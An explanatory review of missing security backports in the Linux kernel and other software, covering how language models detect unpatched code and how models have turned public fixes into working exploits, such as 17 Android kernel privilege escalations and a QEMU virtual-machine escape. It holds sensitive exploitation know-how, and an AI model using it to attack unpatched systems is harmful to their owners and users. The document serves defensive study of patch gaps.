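# AI models that find missing security fixes and write exploits: what the evidence shows

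## What is a missing backport, and why does it matter?

A backport is a software fix that a maintainer has adapted from newer code to an older version that is still supported. Backports are needed because many organisations ship their own versions of another project's code. For example, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, publish their source code, and other organisations adjust it and ship it to their own users. The original project is "upstream", and everyone who ships a copy is "downstream". When upstream developers fix a security flaw in their own code, each downstream copy keeps the flaw until somebody applies the fix there too. A missing backport is a security fix that exists upstream but has been applied only partly, or not at all, to a downstream copy with the flaw.

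Maintainers have dealt with this problem for years. AI models make it more urgent because they can now use a published fix to work out how to attack copies of the software that lack it. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) used a commercially available language model to turn public Linux kernel fixes into 17 working attacks on Android's version of the kernel. Such attacks work only on systems without the fix, so the risk depends largely on how fixes reach other copies and where they get missed.

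### From a commit to a machine

A kernel fix begins as a commit, a recorded change to the code with a short message explaining it. Developers put every fix first into the mainline, the branch where all new development happens. End users aren't supposed to run the mainline. At each milestone, the kernel community splits off a stable branch, which takes bug fixes but no new features. Most stable branches are maintained for two or three months, but the community has maintained some, called long-term support (LTS) branches, for six years. The maintainers of these branches copy suitable fixes from the mainline and publish a new minor release every week or two.

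Distributions such as Ubuntu, Debian and Android then build their own kernels on top of a stable or LTS branch. They mostly take fixes from that branch in batches, and they pick some urgent ones straight from the mainline. The distribution packages the kernel, and the machine's owner installs it. Phones require more steps. Google merges the LTS fixes into its own Android kernels, and a phone maker has to build firmware from one of those kernels before the owner can install the fixes.

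This account of the route follows *An Investigation of Patch Porting Practices of the Linux Kernel Ecosystem*. For that study, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) mined 584,000 commits from the LTS branches and 21 branches of eight distributions, and checked their interpretation with 23 maintainers.

### Where a fix gets lost

A fix is easiest to miss when nobody has marked it as one. The mainline receives a few hundred commits a day, and an LTS maintainer has to decide which of them are fixes and which old branches need them. Two tags help with this. A "Fixes" tag identifies the commit that introduced the bug, and a "Cc stable" tag is the author's request to include the patch in stable branches. About 40% of the commits in LTS branches have neither tag. For those, maintainers rely first on a neural network, which has been used since 2017 to separate fixes from features, and then on reading the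 commits themselves.

Li and colleagues identified likely missed backports by looking at the order in which patches reached an LTS branch. If a patch arrived after one that was newer on the mainline, somebody probably skipped it at first. About 30% of patches arrived out of order. The in-order patches all arrived in under 80 days, while half of the out-of-order ones took more than 100. In the 5.15 branch, 81% of in-order patches had one of the two tags, compared with 26% of out-of-order patches. Missing tags are unlikely to be the whole cause, though, because large patches, which are harder to port, were also about three times as common among the out-of-order patches.

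A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, identified by a number such as CVE-2025-13350. Kernel developers have long held that a security bug is just a bug, and the kernel project has issued its own CVEs since February 2024. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) explains that the project gives a CVE to practically any fix for a weakness and deliberately attaches no severity. Shehada and Qian counted 10,301 kernel CVEs from January 2024 to September 2026, nearly half of them in 2026. Downstream maintainers can't use a label that common to decide what to do first. Google's monthly Android security bulletins are more selective, but they listed only three of the 17 flaws that Shehada and Qian's model had exploited.

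Differences in the older code can also make a fix hard to backport. A fix that relies on a function or data structure added last year won't fit a branch from five years ago. *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts backports into four grades: the patch applies unchanged, it needs a new location, it needs renamed variables or functions, or it needs different logic. In one example, a change is ported from Linux to GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused Android variant. The upstream patch adds a field to a data structure that the older code doesn't have, so whoever ports it must pass the value by hand through a chain of four functions. The best automated tool succeeded on 85.2% of patches in the easiest grade and 24.0% in the hardest. These results are for tools rather than people, but they give a fair idea of where the work gets difficult.

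This difficulty also leads to incomplete backports. A fix may depend on two or three earlier changes, and a maintainer who carries over only one of them can end up with code that nobody upstream ever ran or tested.

Finally, the copy may sit inside another product where no one thinks to look. PANDA, a tool for analysing programs, started as a copy of the machine emulator QEMU and was then developed separately for more than a decade, seldom taking changes from the original. It still had a high-severity flaw from 2019 that QEMU had long since fixed. *Did You Forkget It?* (Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues, 2025) uses PANDA to show that vulnerability databases list the vulnerable versions of an original project but mostly ignore its copies, or forks. Starting from 7,162 projects with known flaws, the researchers traced possibly vulnerable code into 2.2 million forks. That figure is a loose upper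 bound, since many forks are abandoned scratch copies. For a firmer result, they manually audited 195 pairings of a popular fork with a serious flaw. They judged 135 to be unpatched, and maintainers have confirmed nine.

### Why the version number doesn't settle it

In upstream software, the version number shows whether a fix is present, because a flaw repaired in version 5.17.1 stays repaired in every later version of that line. Backporting is meant to deliver a fix without moving users to a new version, so the version number alone doesn't show whether they have it.

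Ubuntu's *CVE-2022-28356* (2022) shows that a fixed package can have a lower version number than the upstream fix. The entry describes a bug in the Linux kernel "before 5.17.1". Ubuntu fixed it in packages 4.15.0-184.194, 5.4.0-117.132 and 5.15.0-35.36, so someone who compared only the upstream numbers would wrongly flag all three as vulnerable. To tell whether a package has the fix, they would need the suffix after the hyphen, which is Ubuntu's own count of its builds, and Ubuntu's record of what went into each build.

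A list of vulnerable upstream versions can also miss a flaw, because a distribution's kernel may have one that no upstream version ever had. Telling reliably whether a kernel is vulnerable requires checking its code, or the vendor's record if that record is correct.

### What a published fix gives away

A zero-day is a vulnerability with no fix, because the maintainers don't know about it or haven't repaired it yet. An N-day is one that is publicly known or already fixed upstream, but still open on systems without the fix (Lefeuvre and colleagues use "one-day" for much the same thing). The patch gap is the time between when a fix is published and when it is installed on the systems that need it. Every missing backport is therefore an N-day whose patch gap has no scheduled end.

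A published fix is useful to an attacker because it is small and exact. Przymus and colleagues found that the median commit that repairs a kernel vulnerability touches one file, adds four lines and removes two. By comparing the file before and after the fix, an attacker can see which function was wrong, and usually how, instead of searching more than 40 million lines of code. The attacker still has to find a way to reach that function and exploit the flaw.

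Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, complained in 2018 that a kernel flaw had been public on a security mailing list for eight days while Debian and Ubuntu both still tracked it as unfixed (quoted in Linux Magazine's *Debian, Ubuntu, and Other Distros are Leaving Users Vulnerable*). He argued that this was long enough for an attacker to write an exploit. Attackers have since taken advantage of such delays, according to *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), a study of how well language models reproduce kernel N-days.

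The usual defence is an embargo, a period in which the people who know of a flaw agree to keep it secret. *Beyond Mythos*, from Ubuntu's maker Canonical, describes how the company's engineers write and test a fix during the embargo, then release it when the flaw is announced. If everyone keeps to the embargo, the only delay left is between release and installation. But embargoes are the exception in the kernel. Developers fix most vulnerabilities in the open, like other bugs, and the CVE typically follows days or weeks later. The commit that fixes such a flaw also discloses it, and attackers can read the commit before most distributions have acted on it.

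### From a bug to control of the machine

"The model found a vulnerability" can mean different things, depending on how far somebody got with it. The usual steps for the memory errors that dominate kernel exploitation are as follows.

At a minimum, a missing backport leaves a bug in the code. The bug may be harmless in practice if an ordinary user can't get that code to run or if the distribution has switched the feature off.

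The next stage is a crash or some other visible sign of the fault, which means somebody has found an input that triggers the bug. A proof of concept usually demonstrates this. An attacker can use it to do damage, such as by crashing a server, but can't yet take anything over.

The next stage is limited memory access, in which the attacker shapes the fault so that the program reveals or changes off-limits memory instead of crashing. At first the attacker may control only the location or only the value, and perhaps not precisely. A stronger version lets the attacker write any value anywhere.

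In the last step, the attacker uses the memory access to change data that controls permissions, and takes full control as the administrator. This is called local privilege escalation when the attacker already has an ordinary account or a running app on the machine. Getting code to run from across a network is called remote code execution. A program that achieves either is an exploit, and a good one works most of the time on a system with its normal defences on.

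Each step eliminates a large share of the candidates. Shehada and Qian tested 152 kernel flaws that seemed to affect Android. Their model could trigger 38 of them from an ordinary app. Permission checks blocked over 60% of the other 114, and roughly 20% depended on features that Android disables. The model gained full control using 17 of the 38 flaws, and an independent check confirmed these results. It also gained full control with two more during development, but not reliably enough to pass the check. It never gained control with the remaining 19.

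In 14 of those 19 cases, the experiment hit its spending limit, often after the model had built some of the intermediate pieces, so a bigger budget might have produced a few more exploits. In the other five, the model concluded that it couldn't build an exploit. One kind of bug it gave up on was a real memory error that could overwrite only unused padding, with nothing useful in reach. The successful exploits didn't all follow the same steps. Ten of the 17 gained the ability to write any value to any address, but three could write only to restricted places and still ended with full control.

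Most missing backports are probably not exploitable. But nobody can tell which ones are without investigating them, and the maintainer deciding which fixes to port usually hasn't done that.

### How often fixes go missing, and how late they arrive

The delay figures below come from two studies with different methods. Li and colleagues measured delays for all kinds of bug fixes on branches up to version 5.15. Shehada and Qian followed only the fixes for their 17 exploited flaws.

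| Route | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mainline to the three newest LTS branches | about 5% of patches took over 100 days | Li and colleagues |
| Mainline to older LTS branches | 15–25% took over 100 days | Li and colleagues |
| Mainline to Arch and Fedora | almost all arrived within 100 days | Li and colleagues |
| Mainline to Amazon's and Android's kernels | about 20% took 100 days or more | Li and colleagues |
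| Mainline to SUSE's enterprise kernels | about 20% took over 300 days | Li and colleagues |
| Upstream to monthly Android kernel branches | median 21.5 days where the fix arrived; at least 71.4 with unpatched branches included | Shehada and Qian |
| Upstream to Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 firmware | median 181 days, from eight cases | Shehada and Qian |

Arch and Fedora keep up with fixes by moving to a new kernel version every two or three months, which automatically brings in every fix but also every new bug. Distributions that stay on one version for years picked up only about 2% to 18% of the bugs that mainline developers introduced over the same period. That is a good reason for a bank or a cloud provider to stay on one version, even though someone must then backport fixes to it.

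Some of the long delays have mundane causes. Ubuntu 18.04 once went 144 days without taking a batch of fixes from its LTS source, and one of Oracle's kernels went 233. Ubuntu's maintainers told the researchers that the company had been busy with other work. They kept maintaining the branch during the lulls, picking individual CVE fixes at about three times the normal rate. Fixes without a CVE had to wait, and in those years far fewer kernel fixes had one.

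Delay figures include only patches that were eventually ported, so the first five rows of the table make the distributions look better than they are. The 2024 study comes closest to counting fixes that were never ported. In a separate comparison, it examined fixes with a "Fixes" tag that Ubuntu and Oracle had picked for themselves but that the matching LTS branch lacked. For roughly 20% to 30% of them, the LTS branch contained the original bug and should have had the fix. For one Oracle kernel, that came to 200 missing fixes out of 934. These include bugs of all kinds, and how many were security holes is unknown.

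The newer Android figures look worse than the older ones because the two studies stopped at different points. In 2024 Android appeared to do best, with 78% of its batch-ported patches arriving within a day of the LTS release, perhaps because one person is a main maintainer of both. But that measurement ended at Google's shared kernel code. Shehada and Qian followed the fixes to the phones, where they took months to arrive. Pixel phones run dated release branches that receive selected fixes rather than all of them. In one case a corrected branch had been available for 76 days while the Pixel 10 went through three firmware releases and two kernel updates without the fix. Four of the eight repairs that did arrive came only because Google moved the phone to a different branch. With only eight repairs, a few more cases could shift the 181-day median considerably. It probably doesn't overstate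 the delay, though, because nine further pairings of flaw and phone were still open when the study ended, half of them after at least 154 days.

Przymus and colleagues give newer figures for the LTS branches, with a median time to a fix that ranges from 1,112 days in the 6.12 branch to 2,677 in the much older 5.4 branch. They count from when a developer introduced the bug, however, so most of that time may have passed before anyone knew about it. Their more useful finding is that flaws scored as critical by outside databases were not fixed any sooner than the rest. Those scores follow something close to a fixed template for kernel bugs, so the problem may lie with the scores as much as with the maintainers.

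### A half-carried change in Ubuntu's kernel

*Breaking the Kernel* (Prashad, 2025) describes a working exploit for Ubuntu's kernel that researchers brought to TyphoonPWN, a security event, in 2025. The exploit used a flaw caused by a partial backport and gave an ordinary user administrator rights.

The mistake was in the code for Unix domain sockets, which programs on one machine use to pass messages to each other. The kernel counts how many parts of the system are holding each message and frees the memory when the count reaches zero. It also has a garbage collector, which clears away messages that no program can reach any more. The kernel used to count two holders for one special type of message. Upstream developers changed that to one and also replaced the garbage collector.

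Ubuntu's 6.8 kernel took the change in counting but kept the old collector. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-13350* (2026), the collector still released these messages as if each had two holders. Each now had only one, so the collector freed memory that other code could still reach and would later use. This kind of bug, called a use-after-free, is a common starting point for turning a crash into control of the system. Each method of counting was safe with its own collector, and only Ubuntu's kernels and those rebuilt from them combined the new counting with the old collector. Seth Arnold of Canonical confirmed this in *CVE-2025-13350 for Ubuntu Linux kernel* (2026), a message he sent to a public security list so that users of the upstream kernel would know they were safe.

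This case is slightly unusual because the backport created the flaw instead of failing to remove one. It is still a good example because the fix was upstream all along, in the part that Ubuntu didn't backport.

Early public records made the bug look less serious than later ones did. On 19 September 2025, Cybersecurity Help's database entry, *#VU115967 Use-after-free in Ubuntu and linux-image-generic-6.8 (Ubuntu package)* (2025), rated the risk "Low", gave no CVE number and listed no public exploit. Ubuntu's own security notice, in the copy kept by Mondoo, said the bug could cause a crash or "possibly" let an attacker run code. The CVE appeared on 5 March 2026, 167 days after the database entry, and by then Ubuntu was calling the bug "a reliable local privilege escalation". INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, rates it high in its record, *CVE-2025-13350* (2026).

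The security notice and the CVE entry disagree about which package version contains the fix. The notice lists 6.8.0-83.83 as fixed, while the CVE entry counts builds from 6.8.0-56.58 up to, but not including, 6.8.0-84.84 as vulnerable. A day after publication, the CVE entry's status table still listed the main kernel package for Ubuntu 24.04, the release with the flaw, as "Needs evaluation". For those 167 days, a scanner that looked up CVE numbers would have had nothing to match, whether or not the machine was patched.

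## How can a model tell that a package lacks a fix?

To find a missing backport, a tool has to identify the upstream commits that fixed security flaws, locate the same code in a downstream copy, and decide whether the copy still has the flaw. Someone then has to work out whether an attacker can reach the faulty code and, ideally, run a test that triggers it. Researchers built tools for most of these steps before language models could read code well. In published tests, language models have clearly improved the comparison between fixed and unfixed code, but they have done less well at recognising security fixes.

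### Which commits are security fixes?

The simplest method uses labels. If a fix has a "Fixes" tag, a script can look up the commit that introduced the bug and check whether the downstream copy contains both that commit and the fix. A copy that has the bug's commit but not the fix appears to be missing a backport. Dan Carpenter, a kernel developer, invented the tag, and Pebblebed's *Who Writes the Bugs?* describes it as standard practice now.

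Much of the kernel's history lacks "Fixes" tags. In *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, Qu (2026) searched the mainline back to 2005 and found about 448,000 commits that mention "fix" in some form. Only about 124,000 of them, or 28%, have a proper "Fixes" tag. From these tags, Qu identified 125,183 pairs of a bug and its fix. Of these pairs, 22% also had a "Cc stable" tag, and only 158 had a CVE number.

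The 28% probably understates how often developers use the tag today. *Bugs fixed and introduced in each kernel release*, a table from the Linux news site LWN, lists no "Fixes" tags in any release from 2.6.12 to 2.6.37, roughly the first five years of Qu's data. Some commits that mention "fix" only correct typos. The 158 is low partly because kernel CVE numbers usually come after the commit, too late to appear in its message. All of these counts mix security flaws with ordinary bugs.

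To catch unlabelled security fixes, researchers trained classifiers on thousands of patches that people had already sorted. *From LLMs to Agents* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared three of these tools with six language models on patches from PatchDB, which holds 12,000 security patches and 23,000 others. It tested the language models in three set-ups. In the first, the models saw only the code change. In the second, they also got the commit message and other context. In the third, they worked as agents that could request such information before answering. The table shows the trained tools and, for each set-up, the language model that Han and colleagues picked as the best.

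| Tool | Correct verdicts | Ordinary patches wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PatchFinder (trained) | 75.3% | 45.9% |
| VCMatch (trained) | 74.3% | 32.7% |
| RepoSPD (trained) | 70.0% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4o, code change only | 57.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with added context | 63.9% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4o as an agent | 57.3% | 14.4% |

Han and colleagues emphasise the agent's low false-alarm rate, but RepoSPD's rate was almost the same and its accuracy was nearly 13 percentage points higher. The added context included the CVE number where one existed, which almost reveals the answer, yet the best model reached only 64%.

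These results have limits. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers capped answers at 512 tokens (a few hundred words), which may have cut the reasoning models short. The numbers also don't fit the mix of patches in PatchDB. GPT-4o's reported precision (the share of flagged patches that really were security fixes) was 86% when it saw only the code change. But it wrongly flagged 20.7% of ordinary patches, which would produce about 4,750 false alarms across PatchDB's 23,000 ordinary patches. Precision then couldn't exceed 72%, even if the model found all 12,000 security patches. The test must have contained a larger share of security patches than PatchDB does, and a far larger share than a maintainer would see in a normal week of kernel commits.

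Language models have done better at sorting fixes already identified as security-related. In *What Do They Fix?*, Li, Pu and colleagues (2025) built DUALLM, a tool that looks for two kinds of memory error: use-after-free, and out-of-bounds access, where a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. Of 69 public exploits for Linux and Android since 2020, 62 relied on one or the other.

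DUALLM first has a large model read the commit message and the change together. The message helps because developers often describe a memory error without naming it. For example, one developer wrote only about subtracting the length of some headers, but a wrong length can lead to an out-of-bounds access. If the message gives no such hint, a smaller model trained for the task reads an extract of the surrounding code. DUALLM sorted 87.4% of known cases correctly, about 21 percentage points more than TreeVul, an earlier classifier that uses only the changed lines. It flagged 111 of 5,140 recent kernel patches, and people confirmed 90 of them. This doesn't measure how many such fixes it missed among the other 5,029.

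Sometimes a maintainer knows the CVE but not which commit fixed it. In *Revisiting Vulnerability Patch Localization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) counted the commits in the version range that had to contain the fix for each of 10,407 CVEs. The median was 70 and the mean was 302, but the average for Linux was 1,832. PatchFinder, which had the most correct verdicts in the table above, ranked the right commit first in only about 23% of cases when choosing from lists like these.

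Tracer, a tool that follows links from advisories and bug trackers, did much better, with a precision of 53%. But it depends on a published link. In a sample of 1,295 flaws, 198 had links that appeared at least ten days late, which is a long time if attackers are reading the commits. Xu and colleagues' method uses version numbers to shorten the list, then has a language model vote on the remaining commits over several rounds. They report that it beats the earlier tools.

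### Finding the same code in the copy

If the downstream project publishes its source code, the traditional method is code-clone search. A search tool splits a program into functions, removes comments and formatting, often replaces names with placeholders, and computes a fingerprint of each function. A downstream function whose fingerprint matches that of the vulnerable upstream function may lack the fix.

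This works well for code that nobody has changed since copying it. But Yang and colleagues point out that, besides renaming things, developers also restructure the control flow, change a function's inputs, or alter nearby code that the fix depends on. A strict search misses these changed copies. Loosening the search finds them but also matches copies that already have the fix, because a typical fix changes only a few lines.

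Many products ship only as compiled programs with the function names removed, which makes a missing fix harder to detect. Compilers also rearrange code to make it faster or smaller, often by copying a short function into the larger one that calls it, which is known as inlining. *Locate, Then Reason* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fix for tcpdump, a program that records network traffic, that raised two length checks from 8 bytes to 12. In an optimised build, the affected function no longer exists separately, so a tool that looks for it finds nothing. Over a quarter of the 496 compiled programs in the paper's test lacked the function under its expected name.

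Newer search tools use a small neural network to turn each function into a list of numbers, so that functions built from similar source code get similar lists. These networks can process only a limited length of code at once, and the rest is cut off. In the dataset that Wang and colleagues used, nearly half of the relevant functions were too long even when the compiler had optimised for small size, and the fix could easily be in the missing part.

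PatchAlign divides each function into overlapping pieces and searches with all of them. It then ranks the candidates by how well the functions around them match, allowing for inlining. The right function was among the top ten candidates 79% of the time with the simplest kind of search, and 97.5% of the time with all the improvements. To keep costs down, a large language model reads only the best candidates after this ranking and throws out those that merely look similar.

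### Is the fix in there?

Researchers have worked on this question since at least 2018, when a tool called Fiber introduced patch signatures. Fiber takes a distinctive feature of the fix, such as a new comparison before a memory access, and looks for it in the compiled program. Later tools compared sequences of instructions, or simulated the code to see which values it would compute and store. All of these tools have trouble because a compiler can change a function more than the fix did.

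Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Lares*, measured how much this matters. They compiled 73 known flaws from four projects, with and without the fix, and tried the tools at several levels of compiler optimisation. BinXray, which compares instructions, was always right when it called an unoptimised function patched, but it recognised only 49% of the patched ones. With optimisation switched on, it stopped working altogether. PS3, a simulation tool, scored 0.83 without optimisation and 0.62 to 0.64 with it. (The score, called F1, combines precision with recall, the share of cases that the tool finds. A perfect tool would score 1.)

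These tools also have to compile both versions of the upstream project for comparison, which can be difficult. In an earlier study, only 25% of the GitHub projects tried compiled automatically.

Lares, the tool that gives the study its name, avoids this by comparing the source patch directly with decompiled code, an approximate reconstruction of the source from the compiled program. A language model finds the decompiled lines that correspond to the patch. A logic solver then checks whether those lines are equivalent to the old or the new version, and the model decides if the solver can't. The solver can recognize, for example, that 0x303 in the source and 771 in the decompiled code are the same number. Lares averaged 0.77, against 0.68 for the best earlier tool. It did about as well on 20 flaws disclosed after October 2024, which the researchers chose so that the model couldn't have seen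 them in training.

That is a real improvement, but hardly enough to rely on. In a test where half of the functions were patched, 72% of the functions that Lares labeled as patched actually were. The other 28% were still vulnerable. Lares also needs another tool to find the function first.

PatchAlign handles both steps, and its results are much better. For each flaw, a language model identifies what distinguishes the vulnerable version from the fixed one and writes a plan for recognising the difference. It then compares the target code with both versions and labels it "vulnerable", "patched" or "uncertain". Wang and colleagues tested this on 62 flaws, again with half of the programs patched. PatchAlign got 97.2% right using decompiled code, compared with 74.6% for React, a recent tool that doesn't use a language model to compare the code.

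In one experiment, React received the code that PatchAlign had located, so both tools judged the same functions. React then failed to find the code in only 9 programs instead of 125, but its accuracy barely changed, to 76.0%, because it wrongly flagged 100 of the 248 patched programs as lacking the fix. PatchAlign wrongly flagged five. Most of PatchAlign's gain therefore came from the language model's analysis of the code. Checking one program for one flaw took about half an hour of processing and cost about 7 cents in model fees.

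PatchAlign gave a definite verdict in 468 cases, and all of them were correct. In 20 others it never settled on the relevant code, and in eight it was uncertain. The researchers count a program as unaffected if the tool can't find the relevant code, and this rule accounts for all nine vulnerable programs that it missed. In one case, the decompiler had mislabeled some fields in an OpenSSL function, and the model relied on those labels and rejected the right function. It got the answer right when it worked from the raw machine instructions instead.

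The main reason for caution is that, for both Lares and PatchAlign, the researchers compiled the test programs from the original project's code before and after the fix. The compiler changed the code, sometimes drastically, but no downstream developer had renamed, restructured or partly rewritten it, and those are the kinds of changes that make backports go missing. The results are good evidence that models can tell whether a fix is present despite a compiler's changes, but only indirect evidence of how they would do on a vendor's kernel with six years of local edits.

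A correct verdict can also mislead if the fix was incomplete. Qu describes a commit from January 2024 that added a missing check to the kernel's packet filter. A year later, a researcher found a way around the check, and the developers had to fix the code again. A tool looking for the 2024 patch would have reported "patched" for a kernel that still had the flaw.

### Searching from an old bug

The same comparison can find flaws that nobody has fixed but that resemble one already fixed, a search called variant analysis. It is useful for missing backports because a downstream copy may contain both the original bug and similar ones. It also works on code that shares no history with the original project.

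*One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes BugStone, a tool that looks for missing fixes in the Linux kernel. A language model turns a single existing fix into a short rule, for example that a certain function can fail and that callers must check its result before using it. An ordinary analysis program then lists every place in the kernel that calls the function. The language model reads each one and flags those that seem to break the rule, and people review the flagged places. In the paper's example, BugStone checked 197 places and flagged ten, of which four broke the rule.

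Older analysers could do this too, but an engineer had to program a separate checker for each kind of mistake. BugStone replaces the checker with a rule written as a paragraph of text. To test how much the rule helps, Wu and colleagues gave six models pairs of buggy and repaired code. They counted a pair as correct only if the model judged both halves correctly, so random guessing would score 25%. Without a rule or an example, four of the six models scored below 25%, and the best reached 37%. With a rule, Llama 4, the model they chose for large searches, went from 17% to 79%. Giving it the original patch instead got it to only 64% and cost more, apparently because patches contain a lot of distracting detail.

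Most of these models were from 2025, and newer ones can probably do more without a rule. Finding a missing backport is still the easier task, because the upstream fix shows the model what to look for.

Companies now use the approach outside research. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a pipeline that the security firm Trail of Bits built with OpenAI's models. The pipeline extracts the pattern behind each old CVE and searches other projects for related flaws. Each candidate must then pass an initial check, two rounds in which other agents try to identify false positives, a duplicate check and a final review before reporting. The firm's engineers manually confirm the remaining candidates. OpenAI says the models are especially effective at this kind of search, which Trail of Bits engineers used on several open-source projects.

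OpenAI, which sells these models, doesn't say in its announcement how many candidates each check rejected, so readers can't calculate the pipeline's precision. OpenAI does warn that the models produce many false positives, and Trail of Bits reviewed every finding before sending it to a maintainer.

### Can an attacker reach it?

To find out whether an attacker can trigger the error, somebody has to trace how outside data, such as a network packet, a file or a request from an app, could reach the faulty function. They also need to know whether the distribution includes that code, what permissions it requires, and whether the attacker can influence the values that cause the error.

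The usual tool for this is a call graph, a map of which functions call which. Call graphs have gaps because programs often choose which function to call only while running, and the kernel does so very frequently. BugStone doesn't try to answer this question, since it looks at one function at a time. Some of the valid problems it found were only performance issues.

A language model can help by reading things that a call graph leaves out, such as build settings and documentation. It produces a plausible argument that somebody still has to check. In the Trail of Bits project, engineers compare findings with each project's threat model, which describes the attackers and inputs the software is supposed to withstand.

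### Why a good detector raises so many false alarms

Suppose 1,000 upstream security fixes are relevant to a distribution and 50 of them are missing. A detector that catches 90% of the missing fixes and wrongly flags 5% of the 950 already in place will report 45 real gaps and about 48 false ones. Slightly more than half of its reports are wrong, even though about 95% of its verdicts across all 1,000 fixes are correct.

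This happens because there are 19 times as many fixes in place as missing ones, so even a small error rate on the fixes in place produces as many false reports as the missing fixes produce correct ones. The effect doesn't show up in tests where half of the programs are vulnerable. The table applies error rates from the studies above to the same 1,000 fixes. The figures for PatchAlign and React come from one test and those for Lares from another, so small differences between them mean little.

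| Detector | Missing fixes found (of 50) | False reports | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 45 | 48 | 49% |
| PatchAlign, using decompiled code | 48 | 19 | 72% |
| React, with PatchAlign's search results | 46 | 383 | 11% |
| Lares | about 34 | about 160 | about 17% |

The rates in every row would probably be worse for code that people have rewritten. If only ten fixes were missing instead of 50, even PatchAlign would be wrong about two out of every three times it reported a missing fix.

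Wu and colleagues tested BugStone on a curated set of code, half of it buggy, and 92.2% of its reports were right. They then ran it on the Linux kernel with 135 rules, and it flagged 22,568 places. They checked a sample of 400 and confirmed 246, or 61.5%.

Base rates explain most of the drop, so it doesn't show that the tool copes badly with real code. In the curated test, BugStone caught about 86% of the bugs and wrongly flagged about 7% of the repaired code. In the kernel, it flagged about 15% of the 148,000 pieces of code it read. If its error rates stayed the same, roughly 10% of all the pieces broke a rule and 57% of its reports should have been right, which is close to what the reviewers found. It also means that more than 8,000 of the 22,568 reports are probably false, and somebody has to read all the reports to find out which.

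### What a running test adds

The best way to reduce false reports is to run the package and test for the flaw. A tester adapts an input that triggered the flaw upstream to the downstream version, runs it, and watches for a crash or a warning from a memory checker. A careful tester then applies the fix and reruns the input. If the fault disappears, the missing fix was very likely the cause. An automatic check like this, which decides whether a claimed flaw is real, is called an oracle. An agent can use one to discard its own mistakes before a person sees them.

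Suppose a test in the example triggers 80% of the real flaws and wrongly confirms 2% of the false reports, perhaps because the input hit a different bug. That leaves 36 real flaws and about one false one, so 97% of the confirmed reports are right instead of 49%, which is accurate enough for a maintainer to act on.

The detector had already missed five of the 50 missing fixes, and the confirmation step leaves nine more among 56 unconfirmed reports. If the maintainer discards those reports, the whole process finds 36 missing fixes instead of 45. An 80% success rate is also optimistic for hard targets such as the Android kernels in Shehada and Qian's study, where permission checks and disabled features made many flaws unreachable.

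A test that fails to trigger a flaw is weak evidence of safety, especially for flaws that depend on timing or unusual load. One kernel bug in Qu's data survived for 19 years, and a developer had to run a stress test in a loop for about 20 minutes to reproduce it. The developer who wrote the first, incomplete fix for the packet-filter flaw noted in the commit message that he hadn't managed to crash the code.

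## What flaws have models found in real software?

In most of the tests above, the researchers knew in advance which programs had a flaw. Models have also found flaws in widely used software where nobody had a list of known flaws to check the results against. Some of these finds began with a published fix that was missing from a downstream copy, another part of the same project with the same mistake, or an outdated component inside another product. In the larger and better-known group of cases, nobody knew of the flaw, so there was no fix to start from.

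Published accounts vary a lot in how much detail they give about the model's instructions, the human help it received, how its findings were checked and what the work cost. The strength of each case as evidence depends on these details.

### A fix missing from a downstream copy

There is little public evidence of models finding flaws in real software. Shehada and Qian's Android experiment tested exploitation rather than discovery. The evidence that models can find missing backports in Linux distribution packages comes mainly from laboratory tests.

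*QEMU and UTM Escape* (Ryan A., 2026) describes an April 2026 case in which the security firm Calif examined UTM, an app that runs other operating systems on Apple devices. The team noticed that UTM's bundled copy of the QEMU emulator, version 10.0.2, was behind upstream. They asked Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to find flaws patched since that version that would let a program break out of a virtual machine, and to audit QEMU for new flaws of that kind.

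Claude found a memory error in QEMU and, over about a dozen short prompts, wrote a working exploit for it. The team then learned that someone had already reported the flaw through ZDI, a programme that buys vulnerability reports. QEMU's developers had fixed it in version 11.0.0, released on 21 April, but hadn't backported the fix to any of the 10.x stable branches. UTM's copy of QEMU still had the flaw.

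That is a missing backport, but it isn't clear how Claude found it. The fix was public, so Claude may have seen it and worked backwards, or it may have found the error independently by reading the old code. Ryan A. couldn't tell which from the transcript. The post also appeared only a week after version 11.0.0, so the fix for the stable branches may have been delayed rather than forgotten.

The check was a good one because a program inside the virtual machine opened the Calculator on the Mac outside it, which doesn't happen by accident. The attack works only if the attacker already controls the virtual machine and UTM is running with two settings that are off by default. Even then, Apple's restrictions on apps would confine the attacker. People chose the target, noticed the old version and told the model when the exploit crashed UTM. The post doesn't include the cost.

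### The same mistake elsewhere in the project

The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Finds 500+ High-Severity Flaws Across Major Open-Source Libraries* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model found a missing bounds check in Ghostscript, a program that processes PostScript and PDF files, by going through the project's commit history. An attacker could use the flaw to crash the program. Anthropic described the general method as "looking at past fixes to find similar bugs that weren't addressed".

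This is variant analysis, but the model did not need to be given an old fix to start from, as BugStone does. ETN's *Claude on omatoimisesti löytänyt yli 500 haavoittuvuutta avoimesta lähdekoodista*, a Finnish report on the same work, says the model had the source code, ordinary Linux commands, a Python interpreter, debuggers and fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs and watch for crashes. It was told only to look for weaknesses in the chosen projects. Anthropic's staff and outside security experts checked the results, and the maintainers have since fixed the Ghostscript flaw. Neither report gives a separate cost for this find. They also do not identify the earlier fix, so it is hard to judge how closely the two pieces of code resembled each other.

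Models can also find one flaw and miss another nearby, even in a small amount of code. Notebookcheck, a technology site, describes two timing errors that came from a single change in 2023 to epoll, a part of the Linux kernel that lets programs wait for many events at once. The code involved is only 2,500 lines long. Anthropic's Mythos model found one of the errors, now listed as CVE-2026-43074, but missed the other, now called Bad Epoll. Jaeyoung Chung, a human researcher, found Bad Epoll and wrote an exploit that gained administrator rights on tested systems about 99% of the time.

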